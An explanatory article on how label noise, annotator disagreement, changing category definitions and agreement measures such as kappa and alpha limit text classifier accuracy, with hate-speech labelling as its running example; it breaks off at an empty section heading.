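# Label noise, changing categories and annotation quality as limits on text classification accuracy, and whether larger models can compensate

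## What can limit a text classifier other than the model?

Text classification assigns texts to categories from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for emails, or sport, business and world affairs for news stories. Most classifiers are built with supervised learning. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this roughly as people labeling a collection of texts by hand and a program learning from those examples how to label new ones. Hand-made labels are also used to measure how well the program does. So when a classifier stops improving, the model is only one possible cause. The labels may be wrong, the category definitions may not settle some cases, or the categories may have changed since the texts were labeled.

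### Building and scoring a classifier

To build a classifier that flags hateful posts on a social network, for example, developers start with a taxonomy, which is a set of categories and their definitions. The simplest version has two categories, "hateful" and "not hateful". The developers also write a codebook, which contains the definitions and instructions that annotators follow. Annotators then read posts and give each one a label.

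Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, made many decisions before training their classifier for English and Danish comments. Their codebook counts a text as hateful if it expresses a wish to degrade, harass or intimidate people over politics or out of discriminatory views. Under its guiding principles, slurs usually count, plainly ironic statements of hate do not, and accusing somebody else of being hateful is not hateful in itself. Five students labelled the first 200 tweets with the research team, who revised the codebook as disagreements came up. At least three students then labelled each of the 5,839 English tweets in the main batch, and they disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for "hateful" was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team used the majority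 label and dropped tweets for which three annotators had picked three different labels (there was also an "unclassifiable" option), which left 5,199. The model was therefore neither trained nor scored on some of the most disputed tweets.

Builders then divide the labelled texts into a training set, from which the model learns, a development set, which helps them choose between versions of the model, and a test set, which supplies the final score and should stay untouched until the end. Dencker and colleagues describe a single 80/20 split, with the smaller part used to choose the model, so their scores may be slightly too high. The labels treated as correct during scoring are called gold labels. They usually come from the same sort of annotators as the other labels, so they may be less reliable than the name suggests.

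The models in that study are encoders, comparatively small language models such as BERT. Builders fine-tune an encoder by continuing its training on the labelled examples until it outputs a probability for each category. The main alternative is to describe the categories in a prompt to a large generative language model (LLM) and ask it for a label.

Accuracy, the share of texts on which the classifier and the gold label agree, is a poor measure for rare categories. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, 150 of them hateful, which is close to the share in Dencker and colleagues' data. A classifier that never flags anything is 85% accurate but finds none of the hateful posts. A second classifier flags 140 posts, 95 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 95/140, or 68%. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags, is 95/150, or 63%. F1 combines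 precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.66 here, although accuracy is 90%. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. The best model in Dencker and colleagues' comparison averages 0.82 across three tasks, which are judging whether a comment is hateful, whether it is constructive, and whether it agrees with the comment it answers. Its F1 is 0.91 on "not hateful" but only 0.67 on "hateful", the category such a system would be built to detect.

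### Three posts that go wrong

Some of the missing 0.33 is surely the model's doing. But consider three posts for which a better model might not help.

Suppose one user replies to another, "This is hate speech and you know it." Under Dencker and colleagues' principles, the reply is not hateful, because it accuses without degrading anyone. A tired annotator might still label it "hateful" because it sounds angry and contains the word "hate". That label would be wrong, and rechecking the codebook would fix it.

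Another user posts a sentence containing a slur, in quotation marks, and adds only "He actually said this." Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the rulebook for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, permits people to repeat slurs in order to condemn or report them, provided that the intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta "may remove" the post. One careful annotator will think the intention is clear here and another will not, though neither has misread anything. The category is underspecified, meaning that its definition does not settle how to label some real texts.

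The last post, "Gay people are mentally ill," illustrates taxonomy drift, which is change over time in the categories, their definitions or the way annotators apply them. Until January 2025, Meta's rules listed "mentally ill" among the prohibited generalizations about protected groups. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) records that the company rewrote the section on January 7. The new text expressly allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, and Fortune (2025) reported that users may now call gay people mentally ill. The revision also removed "I hate" and "I don't respect" from the examples of banned contempt. The same post therefore has a different correct label under the platform's rules. A classifier trained on labels from 2024 will still flag it, and this will be scored as correct on a test set from 2024.

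With real data, the causes are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. For *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020), two trained annotators labelled each tweet and an expert settled their disagreements. In 347 cases, apparently 7.7% of the disagreements, the expert chose a category that neither annotator had picked. The most common such ruling was "criticism" where one annotator had chosen "hostility" and the other had chosen neither, which looks more like the result of a vague boundary between categories than plain error.

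*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the boundary between hate speech and offensive language in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts. Among the disputed test posts, 42.6% had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive", so the annotators agreed that the post was objectionable but not on how severe it was. They also highlighted the words that decided their labels. The highlights of annotators who disagreed overlapped about as much as those of annotators who agreed, and some pairs marked identical words but chose different labels. If carelessness had caused the disagreements, one would expect the highlights to differ more. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators set different thresholds for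 hatred, though they concede that three votes per post cannot rule out some ordinary error.

If they are right, a better codebook may help only in part. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) traces disagreement to flaws in the annotation design, ambiguity in the text and annotators' differing perspectives. Whoever writes the codebook fully controls only the design. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors, which training and clearer guidelines can reduce, from human label variation, in which careful annotators disagree without anyone having made a mistake. A new rule could settle how to label the quoted slur, but it is much less clear that any rule could make everyone agree on where offence ends and hatred begins.

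### Patterns of wrong labels

Label noise means labels that differ from those a correct application of the codebook would give. Both its rate and its pattern matter. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) sets out the usual definitions. Here, x is the text, y is its correct category, ỹ is the label it received and K is the number of categories.

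Under symmetric noise with rate δ, a text keeps its correct label with probability 1 − δ and receives each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability δ/(K − 1), regardless of its content. This can make a large share of a rare category's labels wrong. With 20% symmetric noise in the 1,000 posts above, 30 of the 150 hateful posts lose the "hateful" label and 170 of the 850 harmless posts gain it, so 59% of the 290 posts now labelled "hateful" are harmless.

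Under class-conditional noise, the correct category affects how often labels are wrong and which wrong labels are given. A table of probabilities T describes this noise, where Tᵢⱼ is the chance that a text of category i receives label j. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog, which people are more likely to mistake for a cat than for a fish. In text classification, annotators reluctant to accuse anyone might miss 30% of hateful posts and wrongly flag only 2% of the rest.

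With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the text itself as well as its true category, written P(ỹ | x, y). For example, annotators often miss sarcastic threats but rarely miss open ones. This is the most realistic pattern of label noise and the hardest to model. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed annotation errors in a task where people judge how one sentence bears on another. Measured against a shared consensus label, the chance of error varied far more between documents (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When the paper instead compared each annotator's labels with that person's own later judgement, annotators' stable habits explained more of the variation than the documents did.

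The pattern of label errors also appears to affect accuracy. In one direct comparison, from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), wrong labels on 20% of the training texts lowered a fine-tuned encoder's accuracy by 3.4 points when the errors were symmetric (scattered across the other categories), and by 7.4 points when each error went to the category most easily confused with the right one. These are single runs, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the direction makes sense. Scattered errors leave the correct category well ahead of any other among similar texts, whereas errors concentrated in one category narrow that lead.

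### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who work on classification often say that labels put a ceiling on performance. They can mean quite different things by it.

Errors in the test labels can limit a classifier's score without affecting the classifier itself. If 3% of the gold labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right will score 97%, a limit we can call the test-label ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct, based on 197 clips checked by one listener. A model could score much higher than that only by agreeing with the labellers' mistakes, which can happen because a model trained on labels from the same source may learn them too. The best model in that work scored 86.13%, well below the ceiling, so label quality was not what held it back.

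A different limit, the variation ceiling, comes from disagreement between careful annotators. If six in ten of them would call the quoted slur hateful, and the gold label comes from one of them picked at random, no classifier, however large, can have more than a 60% chance of matching the label on that post. The error that remains even for the best possible classifier is called the Bayes error, or irreducible error. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with emotion labels, is irreducible, though the figure varies considerably with the method of estimation. On HateXplain, the BERT classifier that Muhumuza and colleagues trained was right on 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of the others, as one would expect near such a limit. Disputed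 posts may also be harder for other reasons, however, and the two accuracies do not separate the causes.

The training-label ceiling is the limit that flawed training labels place on a model's accuracy, even when the test set is perfect. The 7.4 points lost to confusable labels are an example. Song and colleagues explain that a neural network can fit a whole training set, including the wrong labels, and that it then performs worse on new texts. Of the three limits, this is the only one that more data or a different model might plausibly raise, since a larger model cannot correct gold labels or make annotators agree.

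### The claim under test

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) argues that label consistency and clean data set the ceiling for classification. Where the taxonomy drifts or the boundaries between labels are underspecified, "switching to a larger model family is often a suboptimal intervention", and the money would be better spent on improving annotation protocols and monitoring. Many practitioners would agree, though the passage does not specify which ceiling is meant.

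In the paper's experiments, Valdes Gonzalez instead compared three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) with two prompted LLMs (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on four public English benchmarks. The LLMs received either instructions alone or instructions with a few examples. The table gives the best macro F1, in per cent, among the encoders and among the LLMs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the better LLM on every benchmark.

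| Benchmark | Categories | Training texts for the encoders | Best encoder | Best prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 25,000 | 94.84 | 96.48 |
| SST-2 (sentences about films) | 2 | 47,144 | 94.42 | 94.41 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 120,000 | 94.63 | 91.35 |
| DBPedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 14 | 560,000 | 99.40 | 98.83 |

The encoders were also far cheaper to run. A million requests on AG News cost about $10 with RoBERTa and $441 with the best LLM set-up. Their speed advantage was less consistent. Claude's median response took more than a second on every benchmark, but GPT-4o answered faster than RoBERTa on the long IMDB reviews.

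These results make a good case for a small model when the taxonomy is stable and there are tens of thousands of decent labels, but they provide little evidence about the claim. All four of Valdes Gonzalez's benchmarks kept fixed categories and their original labels, so the study did not measure the effect of changing either. The paper's statements about drift and annotation appear among its limitations, introduced by "we argue", and none of its experiments test them. The comparison also doesn't isolate model size, because the encoders learned from up to 560,000 labelled texts while the LLMs saw a handful at most. The cost figures cover only running the models, and leave out both training and the annotation that the claim recommends paying for. A proper test would vary the labels and the model separately on the same task and report the cost of each.

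## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Developers rarely have correct answers to check their labels against, so they usually ask two or more annotators to label the same texts independently and measure how often the labels match. High agreement means that different people can apply the codebook with the same result, but that result may still be wrong. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares annotators to witnesses, who may agree only because they share a prejudice.

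### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, written Aₒ, is the share of texts that two annotators label the same way. It works with any set of categories and is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who pick at random will agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Chance matches are even more frequent when one category is very common.

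Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It suits two annotators who have both labelled every text, using categories with no natural order. If the first annotator puts a share p₁ₖ of the texts in category k and the second puts p₂ₖ there, the agreement to expect from luck, Aₑ, is the sum of p₁ₖ × p₂ₖ over all the categories. Kappa is then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator of kappa is how much the two annotators agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that any two annotators could agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

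Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Alpha suits projects with more than two annotators or with texts that some annotators skipped. It compares Dₒ with Dₑ. Dₒ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same text. If two of three annotators call a post hateful and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees and the other two disagree. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, no matter who gave them.

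Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. A dataset builder might count "offensive" against "hate speech" as half a disagreement and "normal" against "hate speech" as a full one. Alpha's value depends on these weights. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with three types of utterance, it rises from about 0.80 to 0.82 when they treat one type as halfway between the other two.

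### Why rare categories lower kappa

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts as hateful or not, and then another 100 from a quieter part of the network.

| | First 100 posts | Second 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "hateful" | 20 | 2 |
| Both choose "not hateful" | 60 | 88 |
| Disagreements | 10 each way | 5 each way |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.23 |
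| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.24 |

In the first set, each annotator calls 30 posts hateful and 70 not hateful. Expected agreement is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52. In the second set, each calls 7 posts hateful and 93 not. Expected agreement rises to 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

The annotators agree more often on the second set, yet kappa falls by more than half. Some researchers call this a paradox, but Artstein and Poesio defend the result. Two people who each flagged seven posts at random would agree on about 87 posts in 100, so high raw agreement is poor evidence that the annotators can recognise hate. Their overlap on the rare category is more informative. In the first set, each annotator flagged 30 posts, 20 of which the other also flagged. In the second, each flagged seven,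 and only two were the same. When a category is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's flagged posts that the other also flagged, which here is two in seven, or 0.29.

Kappa is therefore more useful than raw agreement for judging hate speech labels, but a few labels can change it substantially. If both annotators had flagged two of the ten disputed posts, kappa would have been 0.46 instead of 0.23. This is a good reason to report a confidence interval, as James (2026) recommends in *Counting on Consensus*.

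Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. The coefficient S assumes that chance would spread labels evenly over the categories. It is 0.60 for the first set and 0.80 for the second, which reverses their order. But adding categories that nobody uses would raise S. James also describes Gwet's AC1, which is more stable than kappa when categories are unbalanced but less common in the literature. Publishing more than one figure seems safest. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a comparison of LLMs as safety annotators, reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because some of its labels are almost always "no".

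### Where 0.67 and 0.8 came from

Dencker and colleagues' alpha of 0.46 for "hateful" would count as "moderate" on a scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many medical researchers accept. Computational linguists have mostly followed a stricter convention, in which 0.8 or more is good, 0.67 to 0.8 allows tentative conclusions, and anything lower is suspect.

The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.67 come from a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff on content analysis, a field in which researchers label texts to draw conclusions from the labels themselves. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two labelled variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. He offered 0.67 only very cautiously, and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The thresholds spread through computational linguistics after Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*,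 urged the field to adopt kappa.

Twelve years after that paper, Carletta was among the critics of the 0.8 rule. People who build classifiers use labels to train a program rather than to look for correlations, and Reidsma and Carletta (2008) argue in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that a coefficient alone cannot show whether labels are safe for this use. They simulated 3,000 examples with known correct labels from five categories, then corrupted the labels to imitate annotators with kappas anywhere from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels, which are all a real builder would have, and the correct ones.

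When the errors were random, the network could ignore them even at very low kappas. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, because it was often right where the test label was wrong. Poor agreement therefore does not necessarily limit a classifier's accuracy. When the simulated annotators overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so these mistakes counted as correct and the measured accuracy was too high. If the input predicted the correct category very strongly, this happened only at kappas below about 0.55. If the input predicted it only weakly, this could happen even above 0.8.

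The simulation had one input feature and one kind of bias, while real annotators make a mixture of errors. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details, and *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reports a consistent experimental result, in which errors concentrated in one category reduced accuracy more than scattered ones.

Kappa can rise when disagreement becomes one-sided. If the first annotator had flagged all 20 disputed posts in the first set above and the second had flagged none of them, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but expected agreement would fall to 0.56 and kappa would rise from 0.52 to 0.55. Alpha would stay at 0.53 because it pools the two annotators' labels. James describes kappa and alpha as equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels, which is not quite right. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or a closely related measure when a builder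 tests agreement on a small sample and then has only one person label each remaining text, because every disagreement matters for predicting how reliable those labels will be.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the disputed texts and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement contains a pattern that a model could learn. The test doesn't work with two categories, because one annotator's label on a disputed text always determines the other's. In that case, a builder can at least check whether one annotator flags many more texts than the other.

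Artstein and Poesio reply that agreement studies are meant to test whether people can consistently recognise what a codebook describes, not to predict how well a machine will learn. They add that a model may learn meaningless labels very well. Both points seem logically right to me, and they are compatible, since low agreement can warn of a problem with the codebook even though high agreement does not make the labels safe for training.

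### Asking the same annotator twice

When two annotators disagree, each may be sure of the label or may have been close to guessing. One way to find out is to give them the same texts again later, but few researchers do this. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) found only 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, including offensive language, and repeat the work two weeks later. On average, two different people agreed on 66.7% of the texts, and one person gave the same label both times on only 74.2%. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed on, so a random sample would probably give higher figures. Even so, much of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals labelling inconsistently.

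Repeat labels could plausibly also separate opinion from ambiguity, but the experiment did not confirm this. Annotators who disagree with each other but stick to their own labels presumably hold different views, while annotators who also contradict themselves are probably facing an unclear text. In the experiment, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but agreed poorly with each other. The resulting groups did not differ significantly in how often annotators agreed with each other or with themselves.

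Annotators can also change their labels because they have learned, so perfect consistency over a project would mean that nobody had improved. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied people identifying techniques of social influence. Their average alpha with their own earlier labels was 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between annotators. Experts were more consistent with themselves (0.51) than non-experts (0.39).

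An example from image labelling shows how much agreement depends on how fine the categories are. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) describes webcam pictures of Mount Fuji that annotators sorted into four visibility classes, from "Perfect" to "Obscured". The annotator whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 pictures after three months and changed 54% of the labels. Of the 161 pictures that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed in the same class or moved to the next one. The other 71 apparently went into "Bad", a class for unusable pictures that the original reference labels did not include. If so, the new class accounts for over half of the changes, and the annotator was more consistent than the 54% suggests. When Bible and colleagues merged the visibility classes into "Good" and "Poor", 89% kept their label.

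### Estimating who is wrong

Agreement coefficients give one number for a whole dataset. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 instead estimates how each annotator tends to go wrong, without any gold labels. Every annotator gets a table of error rates like the one for class-conditional noise, with the chance that this person gives label j to a text of category i. If we knew the correct labels, we could fill in the tables by counting. If we knew the tables, we could work out the probable labels. Since we know neither, the method alternates between the two, a procedure called expectation-maximization:

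1. Guess the labels. For each post, the starting probability of a category is the share of annotators who chose it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each category is and to fill in each annotator's table. If the probabilities of "hateful" add up to 50 over all the posts that an annotator labelled, and to 20 over those that the annotator flagged, the estimated chance of flagging a hateful post is 40%.
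3. Recalculate the probabilities for each post. For each category, multiply how common it is by the chance, according to the tables, that each annotator would have given the label they did. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the tables have stopped changing and 15% of posts are hateful. Annotator A flags 90% of hateful posts and 2% of harmless ones. B and C each flag 40% of hateful posts and 5% of harmless ones. If A flags a post and B and C do not, a majority vote would label it "not hateful". Step 3 gives 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.049 for "hateful" and 0.85 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.015 for "not hateful", so the post has a 76% chance of being hateful.

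The multiplication in step 3 assumes that annotators err independently, given the correct category. If most of them miss the same sarcastic threats, the method will treat the shared mistake as the correct label and estimate a higher error rate for anyone who noticed the sarcasm. It also assumes that each post has one correct label, so an annotator who consistently defines hatred differently looks like a bad annotator.

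*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows each group of annotators, such as an age group, its own correct label for each text, instead of a single correct label for everyone. The model assumes that annotator j makes a proper attempt with probability θⱼ, which always yields the group's label, and otherwise picks a label by habit, regardless of the text. Fitting the model estimates θⱼ for each annotator and the probable label for each group on each text. One person's unusual labels lower that person's estimated θⱼ, but the model can keep an unusual label as the group's if members of the group share it.

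Ivey and colleagues first tried this on simulated data, with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 texts. As the groups disagreed about more of the texts, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related models recovered fewer of the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them, with little loss of accuracy on the majority's labels. The test favoured NUTMEG, however, because the simulated annotators behaved as the model assumes. Five labels per text were enough to recover the view of a 30% minority 92% of the time, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15.

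Results on real labels were mixed. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's output better predicted how demographic groups would rate a text's politeness than classifiers trained on majority votes or on the raw labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to hate speech, the difference was not significant. Ivey and colleagues attribute this to a lack of systematic differences between the groups' opinions about offence in these data. If so, NUTMEG may discard genuine differences of opinion along with the mistakes, since it can preserve only differences between the groups it is given.

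### Text, annotator and situation

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew and colleagues start from the causes of a wrong label. They treat labelling as a measurement, much as psychologists treat a test score, and divide its error into three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of text j, ρᵢ is annotator i's stable tendency to err, and σᵢⱼₜ covers circumstances on occasion t, such as tiredness or a noisy room. The parts were estimated from 500 sentence pairs from a natural language inference task, in which four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

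Chew and colleagues report that ambiguous pairs were roughly nine times more likely to get a wrong label, meaning one that differed from the consensus, but this figure is a ratio of odds. For a typical pair, their fitted model implies an error rate of about 6% without ambiguity and 35% with it, or about six times as high. The finding is also partly circular, because they counted a pair as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label as valid, and such pairs naturally collect labels that differ from the consensus. Features of the sentences themselves, such as length and shared words, predicted almost nothing, so it would have been hard to identify the troublesome pairs in advance.

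The evidence about situational effects, such as fatigue, is weaker. To distinguish a tired annotator from a habitually careless one, researchers need labels from the same person on different occasions. The two "trials" in this analysis were two definitions of error applied to the same original labels, so researchers cannot learn much about fatigue from the variation between them.

Two months later, the annotators judged whether their own and each other's labels and explanations made sense, and accepted about 90% of them. Acceptance depended about as much on who was judging as on which pair of sentences they were judging (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 on the model's scale), and some annotators were consistently more willing than others to accept a particular colleague's reasoning. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this task is better described as stable differences in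 interpretation than as errors around a single correct answer. They base this on only four annotators, and concede that two people may also agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

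## What is the highest accuracy that the labels allow?

A classifier can agree with annotators more often than the annotators agree with each other, although many researchers assume it can't. They reason that if two people give the same label to 82% of posts, a model that matches their labels on 82% of posts has nothing left to learn. A team that believes this may stop improving a model too soon, or pay for a new dataset when the old one could still be used to tell good models from better ones.

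### Why models can beat inter-annotator agreement

Suppose two annotators sort posts into "hateful" and "not hateful", each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They give the same label when both are right, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of posts, or when both are wrong, which happens on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. So they agree on 82%. A model that is always right agrees with each annotator on 90%, more than the annotators agree with each other, because only one person's mistakes lower its score.

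Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the source of the assumption that agreement between annotators limits how well a machine can score. They quote six papers that state it, some by leading researchers, but none cites evidence, and a professional literature search service found no source either. They also searched for counterexamples and narrowed about 100 papers to six, which reported 20 systems that scored above the agreement between annotators. The systems' tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks from health records and detecting deception in real trials. The median score of the 20 systems was 0.84, and the median agreement was 0.75.

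These 20 systems disprove the assumption, but they don't show how often models score above human agreement, because the search excluded papers in which no system did. Some of the margins may also be overstated, because researchers usually compare a system's F1 with an agreement measure such as kappa. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not. Boguslav and Cohen correctly reply that chance agreement is close to zero in tasks such as marking names in a text, but some of the 20 systems sorted items into two categories, where chance agreement is substantial.

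Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided both problems with a simulation. Each simulated text had a single feature x, and two annotators independently chose the positive category with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A text with a high x nearly always got the positive label, while a text with x near zero could get either. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training texts, and both labelled the same 100 test texts. Over 100 runs, a simple model (logistic regression) had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators' test labels, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. The average kappa was 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. The model did better because it always chose the more likely category, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one.

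A kappa of 0.16 is unusually low, so Richie and colleagues ran a second experiment with more realistic annotators. They varied how consistent the annotators were and how far apart their thresholds lay. They also gave the annotators a second feature that the model did not have, weighted between zero and half as much as the first. In half of the settings, they also made the model's predictions partly random. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the annotators used the hidden feature, and in seven the model's predictions were also partly random. Different thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

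Richie and colleagues chose the weights of the hidden feature to make both outcomes occur, so the count of 46 does not estimate how often real models exceed human agreement. The exceptions are more useful because they suggest that a model falls below human agreement when it misses something annotators can see or applies what it has learned inconsistently. Older language models missed a great deal, which may be why the assumption once looked true.

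In the first simulation, runs with higher agreement still tended to have higher model scores (a correlation of 0.48). Boguslav and Cohen found a similar correlation of 0.51 across all the systems in their data, including those that did not beat agreement. Richie and colleagues therefore concede that agreement predicts performance, although it does not limit it. They suspect that people mistake the correlation for a limit. This mistake persists in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), which describes its human annotations as "a clear upper bound on achievable performance". The human figure there was an alpha of 1 "by construction", so no model could have exceeded it.

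Current LLMs provide the clearest examples of models above human agreement. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. They labelled the texts themselves, without discussion, and gave the same codebooks to 13 LLMs. On the seven tasks where the three people agreed best, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every LLM except the oldest had an alpha of between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the same 12 LLMs all agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other, with alphas of between 0.29 and 0.44 compared with 0.28. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a trained team would probably have set a higher standard, because they skipped the practice rounds that annotators normally get.

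### The Bayes error

To find the true limit, we need to consider each text separately. Let p(y | x) be the chance that an annotator picked at random gives label y to text x. The best possible classifier chooses the category with the largest probability, and is wrong whenever the annotator chose another. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all texts:

Bayes error = average of [1 − max p(y | x)]

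Here are four posts with invented soft labels.

| Post | Hate speech | Offensive | Normal | Unavoidable error | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| Quoted slur | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.460 |
| Crude insult | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| Football score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0.2375 | 0.705 |

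No classifier can expect to match more than about 76% of the labels on these posts, but two annotators agree on only 70.5%. The chance that two annotators agree on a text is the sum of the squared probabilities of the labels, which is never larger than the probability of the most likely label. The best possible classifier always picks the most likely label, so on average it does at least as well as a second annotator who sees the same text.

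An inequality that Cover and Hart proved in 1967 gives the range of possible Bayes errors for a given level of agreement. They studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar text in the training set. With unlimited data, the most similar text is practically identical, so copying its label is like asking a second annotator. The classifier's error rate is then equal to D, the rate at which two annotators disagree. In the version that Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) use in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, with K categories,

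D / (1 + √(1 − K × D/(K − 1))) ≤ Bayes error ≤ D

For the two annotators who disagree on 18% of posts, this puts the Bayes error between 10% and 18%. It is 10% if every post has the same one-in-ten chance of a wrong label, and 18% if annotators are unanimous on 64% of posts and evenly split on the other 36%. The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 82% and 90%. The 82% agreement rate is the lower bound on this maximum, although it is commonly assumed to be the upper bound.

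Renggli and colleagues built a system called Snoopy that uses this inequality to check whether a project is realistic before anyone trains an expensive model. The user supplies a labelled dataset and a target accuracy. Snoopy represents the data with several existing models, measures the nearest-neighbour error for each representation, and uses the lowest error to estimate the Bayes error. This needs only one label per text. But a real dataset is finite, so the nearest neighbour may be quite different from the text being classified, and the left side of the inequality is only a lower bound. Renggli and colleagues therefore treat the answer as guidance that can be wrong in either direction.

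### How the scoring rule changes the limit

The calculation above assumes that the gold label comes from one randomly chosen annotator. Most datasets use a majority vote instead, which raises the limit. In the earlier example of the quoted slur, if there are only two categories, a classifier that answers "hateful" matches a single annotator 60% of the time, the majority of three annotators 65% of the time, the majority of five 68%, and the majority of 101 about 98%.

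A dataset builder can therefore raise the highest possible score on this post from 60% to 98% by collecting more votes, without changing anyone's opinion. The extra votes make the gold label more predictable, but the label doesn't show that 40% disagree with it. Discarding disputed texts has a similar effect. When Dencker and colleagues dropped tweets with three different labels, they probably raised the score a classifier could reach on the remaining tweets. Two accuracies are therefore hard to compare if one test set has three annotators per text and the other has ten, even when the codebook is the same.

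Builders can also score a classifier's probabilities against the soft label. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving a low probability to labels that annotators often chose. For the quoted slur, the penalty is lowest when the classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 60%. That minimum is the entropy of the soft label, here 0.97 bits. A classifier that is 99% sure of "hateful" has a penalty of 2.67 bits. Both classifiers have the same accuracy, because both choose "hateful", which matches a random annotator 60% of the time.

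### Estimating the limit from a few labels

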